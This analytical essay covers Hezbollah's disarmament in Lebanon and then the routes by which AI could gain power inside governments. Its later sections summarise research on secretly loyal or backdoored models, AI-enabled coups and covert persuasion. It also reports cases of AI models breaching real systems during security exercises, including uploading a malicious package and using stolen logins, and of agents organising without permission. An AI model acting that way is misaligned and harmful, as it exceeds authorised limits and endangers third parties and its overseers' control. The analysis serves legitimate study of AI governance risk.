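On 16 April the United States announced a ten-day ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, and a week later extended it by three weeks. Lebanon promised "meaningful steps" to stop Hezbollah's attacks. Israel promised to end offensive operations but kept the right to act "at any time" against attacks that were planned, imminent or under way. Hezbollah was not a party to the ceasefire, and the fighting eased but did not stop. On 3 June the two governments renewed the ceasefire again and agreed to create "pilot" zones that Hezbollah would have to leave, according to PBS's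 *Israel and Lebanon agree to renew fragile ceasefire, create Lebanese security zones* (2026).

Lebanon, Israel and the United States signed a framework agreement in Washington on 26 June. Naharnet's *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement* shows how it is supposed to work:

1. Israel and the Lebanese army agree on a pilot zone. They had already chosen two.
2. The Lebanese army disarms the groups in that zone and dismantles their sites, and the United States helps both countries verify this.
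3. The army takes full responsibility for security there, civilians return and reconstruction begins.
4. Israeli troops leave Lebanon in stages as this process spreads.

Lebanon also declared that its government alone could make war and peace, and accepted that any new American aid to its army would depend on "verifiable milestones". A later annex was to detail the process.

Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, called the agreement "null and void". According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), he refused to link Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament and wanted Lebanon to rely on that month's deal between the United States and Iran, which called for an end to the fighting in Lebanon. Hassan Fadlallah, a Hezbollah deputy, said the authorities could not impose the agreement without a civil war. At the beginning of December, Israel still occupied part of the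 south.

### The explosives case

The authorities seized the truckload of explosives at Dahr al-Baidar, a mountain pass east of Beirut, on 5 October 2026, according to *Hezbollah supporters protest in Beirut for second evening* (Waked and Gebeily, 2026). Ministers were already arguing over the case that month, which conflicts with reports that date the seizure to November. The four ministers of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party opposed to Hezbollah, boycotted the cabinet on 29 October, accusing it of deliberately delaying the case's referral to the Judicial Council, according to *LF to boycott cabinet until explosives case referred to Judicial Council* (Naharnet, 2026).

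On 1 December, eight weeks after the seizure, the cabinet sent the case of the 13 accused to the Judicial Council. The choice of court was important because the military court had let Hezbollah's men off so lightly in March. PressTV's *Hezbollah ministers walk out as Lebanese government moves against resistance* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, said the cabinet made the referral without a vote. Waked and Gebeily described the referral as the first such step by a government against Hezbollah. The accused still have to stand trial, and a conviction would be a better test of the state's authority than the referral.

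Hezbollah tried to stop the decision with a rally and then tried to punish the government for making it. Naharnet's *Hezbollah supporters rally, block roads as cabinet refers explosives case* (2026) noted that the Associated Press saw thousands of people at the first rally, while AFP saw hundreds. On 2 December men on mopeds converged on central Beirut, and some shot fireworks toward the Grand Serail, the seat of government. Two days later protesters threw stones and firecrackers at troops there, and the troops responded with tear gas.

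Salam said that more than 80 soldiers and members of the security forces had been hurt by 5 December, the fifth day of protests. Al-Monitor's *Hezbollah vows to protest Lebanon govt 'indefinitely' as violence flares* (2026) quoted Qassem as promising to continue by "all peaceful, political and popular means". He also called on the government to reverse the March ban, but Salam refused, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026). In August 2025 Hezbollah had said it would ignore the order to disarm. Qassem would have had little reason to demand the ban's repeal if Hezbollah could ignore the ban too.

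### Why the state gained ground

In May 2008 Siniora's cabinet challenged Hezbollah's telephone network and had to back down eight days later, after Hezbollah's fighters took west Beirut. The present government has done far more to threaten Hezbollah's weapons, and it has not revoked any of its decisions.

Hezbollah did not have the blocking third of seats needed to veto decisions in either cabinet, and in 2008 it had no ministers at all. This explains how the government could make its decisions, but not why those decisions survived.

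Foreign pressure was not new either. The UN Security Council first demanded that Lebanon's militias disarm in 2004, and Washington supported Siniora too. American pressure probably explains why the cabinet acted in August 2025 and adopted the aims of an American paper. But two decades of similar demands had achieved little while Hezbollah was strong.

The biggest change was in Hezbollah's military strength. It lost Nasrallah and thousands of fighters in the war of 2023 and 2024, and the government's first disarmament order came a little over eight months after that war ended. Hezbollah could presumably still overrun a few neighborhoods in Beirut, since it fought the Israeli army for months in 2026. But its losses could have made an operation like the one in 2008 too damaging to attempt. It would have had to take fighters away from the south, and a battle in Beirut might have endangered the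 hundreds of thousands of its constituents who had fled to areas where other communities lived.

This is hard to separate from the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria, which came less than two weeks after the ceasefire of November 2024. Hezbollah lost an ally and its main land route for Iranian weapons just when it needed to rearm. Assad's fall probably slowed Hezbollah's recovery more than it changed the balance of power inside Lebanon, and Iran still found ways to send money and officers.

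Berri distanced himself from Hezbollah too late for this to explain the first decisions. His ministers walked out with Hezbollah's in August and September 2025, and Amal criticized the order to disarm. The split became visible after March 2026, when he felt that Hezbollah had deceived him about its plans for war. By December, Amal's ministers stayed when Hezbollah's left, and Berri had ruled out leaving the government. This made it harder for Hezbollah to claim that the cabinet was excluding the Shia, and it gave Shia who disliked the government's decision a way to object without joining the protests.

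The threat of American sanctions may explain some of Berri's caution, but he must also consider voters in the south. In January 2026 he said that people there were "thirsty for the army's presence and protection". That does not mean he would help disarm Hezbollah by force.

### What the army can do

The Lebanese army is small and badly paid. When the cabinet welcomed the disarmament plan, Morcos warned that the army's means were "limited in terms of logistics, material and human resources", according to Al-Monitor (2025). Five days later the United States approved $14.2 million to help the army dismantle weapons caches. This was only part of American aid, but it came to less than $200 per soldier. The $14.2 million equals about nine days of Hezbollah's reported budget for fighters and weapons, which is $50 million a month.

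The army's cohesion is a bigger worry than its funding. Many soldiers are Shia, and fear of a split kept the army out of the fighting in 2008. The signs were better in 2026. In July, soldiers raided parts of Beirut's southern suburbs looking for people wanted for shooting at a funeral, came under fire and arrested five, according to L'Orient Today's *Army conducts raids in Beirut's southern suburb, arrests 5*. In December, troops reopened roads and guarded government buildings for days, apparently without large-scale desertions. But the July raid targeted individual suspects, and clearing a road is much easier than searching the same suburbs for rockets. Commanders have not yet asked their troops to carry out such a search against armed resistance.

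The Lebanese army also cannot clear land that Israel occupies. When the army works next to that land, Hezbollah can accuse it of helping the occupier.

The army will also lose its main foreign partner in the south when the UN peacekeepers' mandate ends on 31 December 2026. The peacekeepers have helped the army deploy there and have found tunnels and weapons. In June the UN secretary-general proposed a successor force of 1,980 to 5,525 uniformed personnel. The smallest version could do little to verify disarmament.

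Above all, the government wants to avoid a civil war. Salam said in March that threats of one "no longer convince anyone", according to Naharnet's *Cabinet bans Hezbollah military activities, demands group to hand over arms*. But he has avoided ordering the army to take Hezbollah's main arsenals, which would test that claim. His government has done the most against Hezbollah where the group was least likely to fight, such as in a cabinet vote or at a checkpoint.

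### The argument over the weapons

Hezbollah's best argument for keeping its weapons is based on what happened after the ceasefire of November 2024. By August 2025 it had claimed one attack across the border, and the Lebanese army was taking over its positions in the south, but Israel was still striking Lebanon almost daily and holding five hills there. According to a UN report, Israeli operations killed at least 79 Lebanese civilians between the ceasefire and 20 June 2025. On this view, disarming first would give up the only thing Israel might want in exchange for withdrawing, with no guarantee that Israel would then leave.

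Mohammad Haidar, Hezbollah's labor minister, asked the cabinet how he could tell a young man who feared for his life to surrender "the only guarantee that protects him". The Lebanese army cannot shoot down Israeli aircraft, and the framework agreement would dismantle Hezbollah's military sites without giving the army a comparable deterrent.

The government can answer that the weapons have not protected anyone. Hezbollah opened fire in 2023 and again in 2026, and both times Israel invaded. In the second war, the area Israel occupied grew from five hills to a broad strip of the south, and Shia towns suffered most of the damage. The government also says that no party may decide to go to war on behalf of the whole country. L'Orient Today quoted Salam in March as saying that "the decision of war and peace rests exclusively" with the state.

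The government has the better case on who should decide when to use force. Even if Lebanon needs rockets to deter Israel, that doesn't mean Hezbollah alone should choose when to fire them. Hezbollah is more convincing on whether it should disarm before Israel withdraws. Someone who accepts that the state should control all weapons could still reasonably refuse to hand them over while Israel occupies the south and reserves the right to strike. The government asked the ceasefire's guarantors to restrain Israel, but it could not promise its citizens that they would succeed.

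### How the IRA disarmed

The IRA fought for about three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, supported the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, which created a government shared between unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The agreement gave the parties two years from that May's referendums to get all paramilitary groups to disarm, but the IRA took more than seven.

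Sinn Féin entered the shared government in December 1999, before the IRA had given up any weapons. Britain suspended the government two months later because the IRA had still not disarmed, then restored it in May 2000 after the IRA promised to put its arms beyond use. The IRA first destroyed some weapons in October 2001. Britain suspended the government again in 2002. In July 2005 the IRA ordered its members to end the armed campaign. That September an international commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had watched. The commission did not publish a list of the weapons but said that what it had seen matched the security forces' estimates.

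Power-sharing was still suspended when the IRA disarmed. It resumed in May 2007, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the police. Disarmament was therefore one of the conditions for Sinn Féin's return to office.

| Condition | Northern Ireland | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting ceasefire | The IRA's ceasefire largely held from 1997 | Fighting continued after the truce of April 2026 |
| Withdrawal of opposing troops | Britain reduced its garrison as the IRA disarmed | Israel wants verified disarmament first |
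| Trusted witnesses | An international commission and two clergymen | The United States, working with Israel and Lebanon |
| Something to gain | Office, prisoner releases and police reform | Reconstruction money, but Hezbollah already has office |
| Leaders who would accept | Sinn Féin's leaders persuaded the IRA | Qassem refuses, and Berri does not command the fighters |
| No patron rearming the group | Libya's shipments ended in the 1980s | Iran still pays for new weapons |

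Lebanon has some of the conditions that helped in Northern Ireland. The Shia already have guaranteed seats in parliament, and Hezbollah could remain a party without its weapons. Berri can carry messages between Hezbollah and the government. The framework agreement mentions the release of detainees, which was an important incentive for the IRA.

The greatest difference is that Britain both demanded the IRA's weapons and controlled the army the IRA wanted to leave. It could close a base or release a prisoner in response to progress. Lebanon's government wants Hezbollah's weapons, but Israel controls the troops and the air strikes, so Salam cannot offer Hezbollah the concession it says it wants most.

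Hezbollah also has more to lose than the IRA did. The IRA had rifles, explosives and a small active membership, and it never dominated the government of Northern Ireland. Sinn Féin gained power by joining that government and later became its largest party. Hezbollah has already been the strongest force in Lebanon, so becoming an ordinary party would make its decline permanent.

The Irish case shows that disarmament can still succeed after a missed deadline. But the IRA was mostly observing a ceasefire while politicians argued about its weapons, so the five-year delay led to relatively few deaths. In Lebanon, a delay gives Hezbollah time to rearm and Israel a reason to keep striking.

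The pilot zones are the closest thing Lebanon has to the Irish exchange of concessions. If the army cleared one zone and Israel then left it, Hezbollah would find it harder to argue that disarmament brings nothing in return. If Israel stayed, Salam would have little to offer the residents of the next zone. Either result would be more convincing if the inspectors were not from the United States, which Hezbollah does not regard as neutral.

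## By what routes could AI gain power inside a government, and how far has each gone?

AI could gain power inside a government in four ways. Officials might come to depend on it, let its advice shape their decisions, use a system that someone else secretly controls, or buy it from a firm that can dictate terms. Governments are following the first route most openly, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI agents to run half of its federal operations within two years. In experiments, AI has been very persuasive when arguing openly but has had little success influencing people covertly. Nobody has publicly shown that a government is using an AI secretly controlled by someone else. Suppliers already have leverage over states, although the best example, Starlink in Ukraine, is a satellite network rather than an AI system. On most of these routes a person or a firm would hold the power, but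 if officials came to depend on AI, it could be that no one in particular would hold it.

Hezbollah fought and bargained for its place in the Lebanese state, whereas governments are installing AI themselves, usually to save money or time. Here, "embedded AI" means an AI system that a government relies on to advise, decide or act within its own institutions.

### Dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of this route. The title refers to humans losing influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on.

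States serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, carry out orders and apply the law. A government that treats people too badly loses revenue or finds that its police refuse to act. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive. It is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

AI could make several parts of the state less dependent on people. If AI does most of the work in an economy, the government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, there are fewer soldiers who could disobey, and the police can stop a protest before it grows. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need an AI to understand their own rights.

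The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Because it hardly taxes its people, it can be less responsive to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so a state with strong institutions can apparently stay responsive when it needs less of its citizens' money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, and AI might remove that need too.

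AI could gain power inside a government without anyone planning it. A country that keeps humans in charge of defense or economic planning may fear falling behind one that does not. Software is cheaper than staff and can run around the clock. Leaders may also like AI officials because they do not take bribes or build a following of their own. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that together these decisions could leave voters and politicians formally in charge of a government they can no longer control.

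Applied to a single ministry, the process might go like this:

1. The ministry gives an AI agent some routine work, and staff check every result.
2. The agent handles more cases than staff can check, so they look at a sample. If 50 people can each review 40 decisions a day and the agent makes 20,000, they see one in ten.
3. Experienced staff leave, and their replacements have never done the work by hand.
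4. The ministry buys a second AI to check the first.
5. Switching the system off would now stop the service, so the minister keeps the legal power to do it but cannot afford to use it.

Iraq's finance ministry was in a similar position when it paid the PMF without seeing the fighters' names.

A government loses control to an AI system once its officials can no longer tell when the system is wrong, or can tell but have no other way to do the work. Dependence alone is not enough, since every ministry depends on electricity and the power company still does not decide who gets a pension.

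#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the most ambitious plan, which is to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal. The government's own announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, reports that the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the systems would be used "for autonomous execution and decision-making" and that AI models could already manage operations and act "without human intervention".

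In the same announcement, the government says it will assess ministers and directors-general on how well and how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a strong reason to delegate. It also promises to assess performance and impact as the project spreads, but it mentions no reward for an official who finds an agent's mistakes or decides that a task should stay with people.

By the summer the cabinet had approved a first list of services to convert, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a program to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office. The government had also launched its first four agents, which Dubai Media Office lists as procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. The procurement and tax auditing agents could matter a good deal, because they bear on who wins public contracts and whom the tax authorities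 investigate.

In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, foresight and policy. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gave the official line as "Human leads, AI enables", which is hard to reconcile with agents acting without human intervention. Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, noted the same tension and added that the UAE had not yet published its rules on which tasks an agent may decide alone. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent that audits taxes picks the cases or only suggests them.

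The 50 percent target is also vague, because officials have applied it to sectors, services, operations and tasks, which are very different things to count. In late November the cabinet approved "Mira", an agent meant to guide people through government services, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. A government could convert many services like this without handing over any decision that people would fight about.

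#### Albania's virtual minister

Albania gave an AI a higher title but much less power in practice. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella to his cabinet and put it in charge of public procurement. He promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption.

Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people find services and get official documents. Albania's information agency had built it with Microsoft. Its known work has been mostly clerical, apart from a recorded speech to parliament that opposition deputies tried to drown out. Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step.

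The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. Unlike an ordinary minister, Diella cannot resign, contradict the prime minister or go to prison, so the appointment, if it ever affects tenders, would give more power to Rama and the agency that maintains the software. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation concerned people, not the software, but it shows why people would still be tempted to influence a decision made by a computer.

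#### Japan and the United States

Japan has more users of its government AI platform than the UAE has trainees, and its rules are much stricter. *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a briefing by Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), describes a trial of the platform, called Gennai, for about 180,000 officials, beginning in May 2026. On 20 October the agency began to add agents. One version carries out several tasks from a single instruction. A second, due around December, will be able to browse websites, run commands and chain together hundreds of steps.

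The agency published its rules for Gennai the same day, and *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) describes them. Officials must understand the basis and limits of what the AI produces, and they remain responsible for the final decision. They may not copy unchecked output into official documents or run a process they do not understand. If something looks wrong, they must stop the agent and report it. They must also maintain their own expertise and judgment. Only staff who pass a literacy check and have an administrator's approval will get the more powerful tool.

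These rules address both signs of lost control, but they rely heavily on the person who wants to finish sooner. It is hard to see how an official could honestly claim to understand several hundred automated steps. Under the first principle, staff should use AI actively and not avoid it too much. According to Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), another machine-written summary, the rules have only two levels of risk, and the user decides which one applies.

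The Digital Agency also wants officials to turn the know-how built up over their careers into "skills" that AI agents across the government can use. This could preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when officials retire, but it could also mean that fewer people need to learn it.

In the United States, staff cuts are pushing in the same direction. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wants agents to have "minimal privileges" and would let them run alone only on well-analyzed networks under continuous monitoring (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, disagreed and wanted to keep humans in the loop.

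Rojas was giving his own view, which does not prove that his department has stopped checking anything. But his description matches the second step of the process above, and he attributed it to a shortage of people, not to confidence in the software. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, but does not help anyone notice that it has been turning down the wrong applications for a year.

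Officials elsewhere share the worry. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) that capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep these systems safe. Its members work for governments that are adopting the technology, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

So far, the evidence shows that governments are delegating work to AI quickly, but not that any has lost the ability to take it back. If one did, it might be hard to say who had gained power. A Hezbollah loyalist who holds up a decree in a ministry wants something in return for letting it through. An AI agent that thousands of offices cannot do without might have no demands, and its errors would become the way the state works. The people who write the agent's instructions and decide what counts as a good result would still have the most influence.

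### Advice and persuasion

An AI that cannot sign a decree may still influence the person who does, as any adviser can, by choosing which facts to present and which option to recommend. A single AI system can do this on a larger scale, advising every official at once with the same bias each time.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested AI against debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more convincing result, because giving money takes more commitment than agreeing with an argument.

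That study concerned open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

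The most likely explanation is the amount of argument people received. A covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Even then, it cannot press the point without giving itself away. An open persuader can spend the whole conversation on one question, ask what the other person thinks and answer each objection. This fits earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in 2025 and based on almost 77,000 people. Chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts and evidence, which is difficult to do in passing. The same techniques also made the chatbots less accurate.

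The two treatments differed in how much and how directly the chatbot argued, as well as in whether it hid its purpose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. A covert chatbot that talked about the policy every day might have been more persuasive, though users might also have noticed what it was doing.

These results are partly reassuring for governments. The method that would be hardest to detect had little effect, and the one that worked is one that people can see and answer. But an official who asks an AI for a recommendation may face a combination that neither experiment tested. She raises the subject herself, wants a full argument, and may act on it the same day. If the system is slanted, she has a long conversation, as in the open treatment, with a system whose purpose is hidden, as in the covert one. Both experiments also measured members of the public, who know less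 about most policies than the officials responsible for them.

Governments already use AI for work close to advice. At the end of October, Japan's Digital Agency released a trial tool that helps officials prepare ministers' answers for parliament. According to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, the tool searches past answers and supporting documents, organizes them and drafts a reply. The agency had 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries evaluate it, and plans a full release for the session that starts in January. The agency warns users that the tool may present false information convincingly.

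A minister's answer in parliament commits the government, and later answers have to agree with it. A drafting tool that regularly overlooked one kind of precedent could therefore shift a policy without anyone arguing for the change. Officials short of time are the least likely to look for what it left out. A US State Department manager gave a rough idea of the time involved, telling the October conference that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week.

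No experiment or leak has yet shown a government changing a decision because an AI slanted its advice. If that happened, the power would belong to whoever caused the slant, such as a company that trained the model or an official who wrote its instructions. If the slant came unintentionally from the training data, the advice would still have an effect, but no one would be using it for a purpose.

### Hidden control by a person or faction

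Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who would use AI to seize a state. It starts from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all their work, a very small group could rule without their consent.

The paper describes three ways this might happen:

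- **Singular loyalty.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey its leader. A president might insist that military systems follow the commander-in-chief, for example, and nobody might settle what they should do when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against those it openly works for. It appears to follow the law and serves its real master when the chance comes.
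- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks that nobody else can match.

Human forces can change sides, as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces did against Omar al-Bashir. A ruler whose machines had been reliably trained to obey him would not face that danger, because neither his opponents nor his allies could persuade them to defect.

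A secret loyalty could also spread from one generation of AI to the next. Developers increasingly use AI to build new models, so a company leader who controlled a compromised model might have it build the same loyalty into its successors. A ministry or an army could later use some of those successors. Forethought considers leaders inside AI companies the greatest danger here, because they are closest to the training and may have few human employees left who could notice the tampering.

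The argument makes the strong assumption that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. In April 2025 the paper said this was far beyond the systems of the day, but AI has become much more capable since then, so that is less reassuring now. The first two routes also require governments to put AI in positions where it can use force or stop others from using force. An AI agent that audits taxes could help a ruler harass opponents, but it could not hold a capital by force.

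Another objection is that companies and governments will train these systems to obey the law and test them before giving them weapons. Forethought agrees that there will be pressure to do so, but replies that leaders will push the other way, that military competition encourages haste, and that it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis. This seems right about open loyalty, since heads of state already demand it from people. It is more doubtful about secret loyalty, because the plotter would have to hide it from colleagues, outside testers and rival companies, and then trust a system that had learned to deceive everyone else.

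There is some experimental evidence that hidden behavior in an AI can survive testing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organizations trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. The researchers had planted it themselves in order to study it, so the experiment does not show that anyone has built an AI to secretly serve a politician or an executive. No such case in a government has come to light, but this is limited evidence that none exists, because a secret loyalty that worked would also have gone undetected.

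Japan's rules for Gennai offer some protection. They separate the people who develop the platform from those who operate it, require approval for changes to the live system, and call for audit records that nobody can alter. A single insider would struggle to change the platform unnoticed. But these controls begin when a model reaches the agency, so they would not reveal a loyalty that someone had trained into it earlier.

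Forethought therefore wants developers to audit their models and training data for hidden loyalties, and to give several independent groups access to their best systems. It advises governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Some would still help, because a leader who had to dismantle them in public would warn everyone else.

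On this route, an official or a company executive would hold the power and would use the AI to gain it. The paper makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to be loyal, which might take the state from the plotters after they win.

### The supplier

An AI supplier can influence a state openly, without any hidden loyalty, by refusing a request, changing its terms or threatening to stop the service. A ministry that rents its AI does not own the tools its officials work with, unlike the modern state Weber described. Whether this gives the supplier power depends on which of the two could more easily do without the other.

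#### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the best-documented case. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. The army soon relied on it to fly drones and connect its units at the front.

That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the waters around Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive that September, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if it was, the refusal over Crimea meant that the head of a private firm decided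 whether an army could carry out an operation.

Ukraine had no adequate alternative to Starlink. In the spring of 2025 it had about 50,000 Starlink terminals, while Eutelsat, the main European competitor, had fewer than 1,000 there. Poland was paying about $50 million a year for part of the service. Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. When Poland's foreign minister then suggested that Poland might look for another supplier, Musk answered that there was no substitute. He also promised never to turn Starlink off.

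SpaceX could do without Ukraine's business, but it relied more on the US government's. The government and SpaceX could each badly hurt the other, so neither could dictate terms. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to carry astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and the government kept the contracts.

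The firm's power over Ukraine therefore depended partly on the United States, which could regulate SpaceX, pay it or compel it. Ukraine had to hope that Washington would do so on its behalf. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the arrangement depend less on one man's decisions.

#### Are AI suppliers as hard to replace?

Starlink was hard to replace because no rival had the thousands of satellites it needed. Several companies sell AI models of roughly similar ability, so a government that falls out with one can in principle move to another. Switching is still difficult because the government has written instructions and built database connections for the old model, and its staff are used to working with it. An agent that performs hundreds of steps may also behave differently on a new model, so someone has to test it again.

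Japan has planned for this more carefully than most. Its AI plan of July 2026 calls for a platform that does not depend too heavily on particular suppliers or models (デジタル庁, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*, 2026). The rules for the platform, Gennai, list three aims for AI sovereignty: autonomy, the ability to replace a system, and the ability to withstand being cut off. A procurement guideline that took effect in September treats being able to change the model later as a basic requirement, according to Hamamoto's *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (2026). Japan has also chosen some domestic models for the platform, which would protect it from a foreign government as well as a foreign company. If the domestic models are weaker, that protection will mean lower quality.

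The UAE is relying on having many partners to avoid depending on any one of them. In November it brought 17 into its program, according to Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them and describes FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure. Losing one partner could still stop a service if the partners do different jobs, and a single US government decision could affect all four named companies because they are American.

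| Buyer and supplier | If the supplier stopped | If the buyer left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and SpaceX | The army would lose most of its battlefield internet | SpaceX would lose a small part of its income |
| The US government and SpaceX | NASA would lose its main way to launch astronauts | SpaceX would lose one of its largest customers |
| Japan and one model supplier | The platform should be able to switch models, if the rules work | The supplier would lose access to about 180,000 users |
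| The UAE and one FedAI partner | The effect would depend on whether another partner does the same job | The partner would lose a government that wants to be a showcase |

The last two rows are predictions, since neither government has yet had to replace a major supplier in a dispute. A rule that a ministry must be able to change models is useful only if the ministry has tried changing them. A ministry that switched suppliers for a week each year would know how long the change takes, what breaks, and which staff can still do the work by hand.

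On this route, the power would belong to the firm or to the government that can give the firm orders. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress told the October conference that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". States have long dealt with private utilities, usually by regulating them and forbidding them to cut off customers at will. A country can do this to a company within its borders, but Ukraine could not do it to SpaceX, and a government that rents AI agents from abroad would have the same problem.

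## Could an AI become an actor of this kind?

No embedded AI is known to hold power the way Hezbollah does. Some systems already have a role in official decisions, and a government that depends on one could find it very hard to remove. None is known to use that role to pursue its own aims, or to have a following that would defend it. In tests, however, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, and in July 2026 about 1,200 of them organized themselves for several days without their developer's permission. Switching off an AI is easier than disarming a militia, but the AI's influence could be harder to notice. Governments can protect their ability to remove an AI, although every safeguard takes time or money and can fail.

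### Six conditions

The Lebanese and Iraqi cases suggest six conditions that a hybrid actor meets.

| Condition | What would meet it | Hezbollah | Embedded AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims of its own | It keeps pursuing something its operator did not ask for | Keeping its weapons and fighting Israel | No known case |
| Command the host does not control | Its parts take orders that the host cannot stop | Its own Shura and Jihad Councils | No known case in a government |
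| Role in official decisions | Its output settles cases or narrows officials' choices | Ministers, deputies and civil servants | Partly met |
| Constituency | People would resist its removal | Much of the Shia community | Many users, little sign of loyalty |
| Coercion or costly withdrawal | It can harm the host, or the host cannot bear its absence | An army, and until 2025 a cabinet veto | Costly absence is plausible |
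| Outside resources | It would keep running if the host stopped paying | Iranian money and its own businesses | Suppliers have them, the systems do not |

An AI would be a separate actor only if it had its own aims and its own command. If it met only the other conditions, it would add to the power of whoever controlled it, as a ministry adds to the power of the party that runs it.

### Does it have aims of its own?

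When Hezbollah and Iran want the same war, outsiders struggle to tell whether Hezbollah chose it. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI has aims of its own, because its behavior normally serves a task that someone gave it. The clearest evidence of such aims would be if, across many different tasks, the AI kept working toward something neither its users nor its developer wanted.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

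In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then restarted it from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. This made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

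Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic described two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were willing to cause harm to finish a task, and they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models chose harmful ways to pursue a goal someone else had set, which falls short of having aims of their own.

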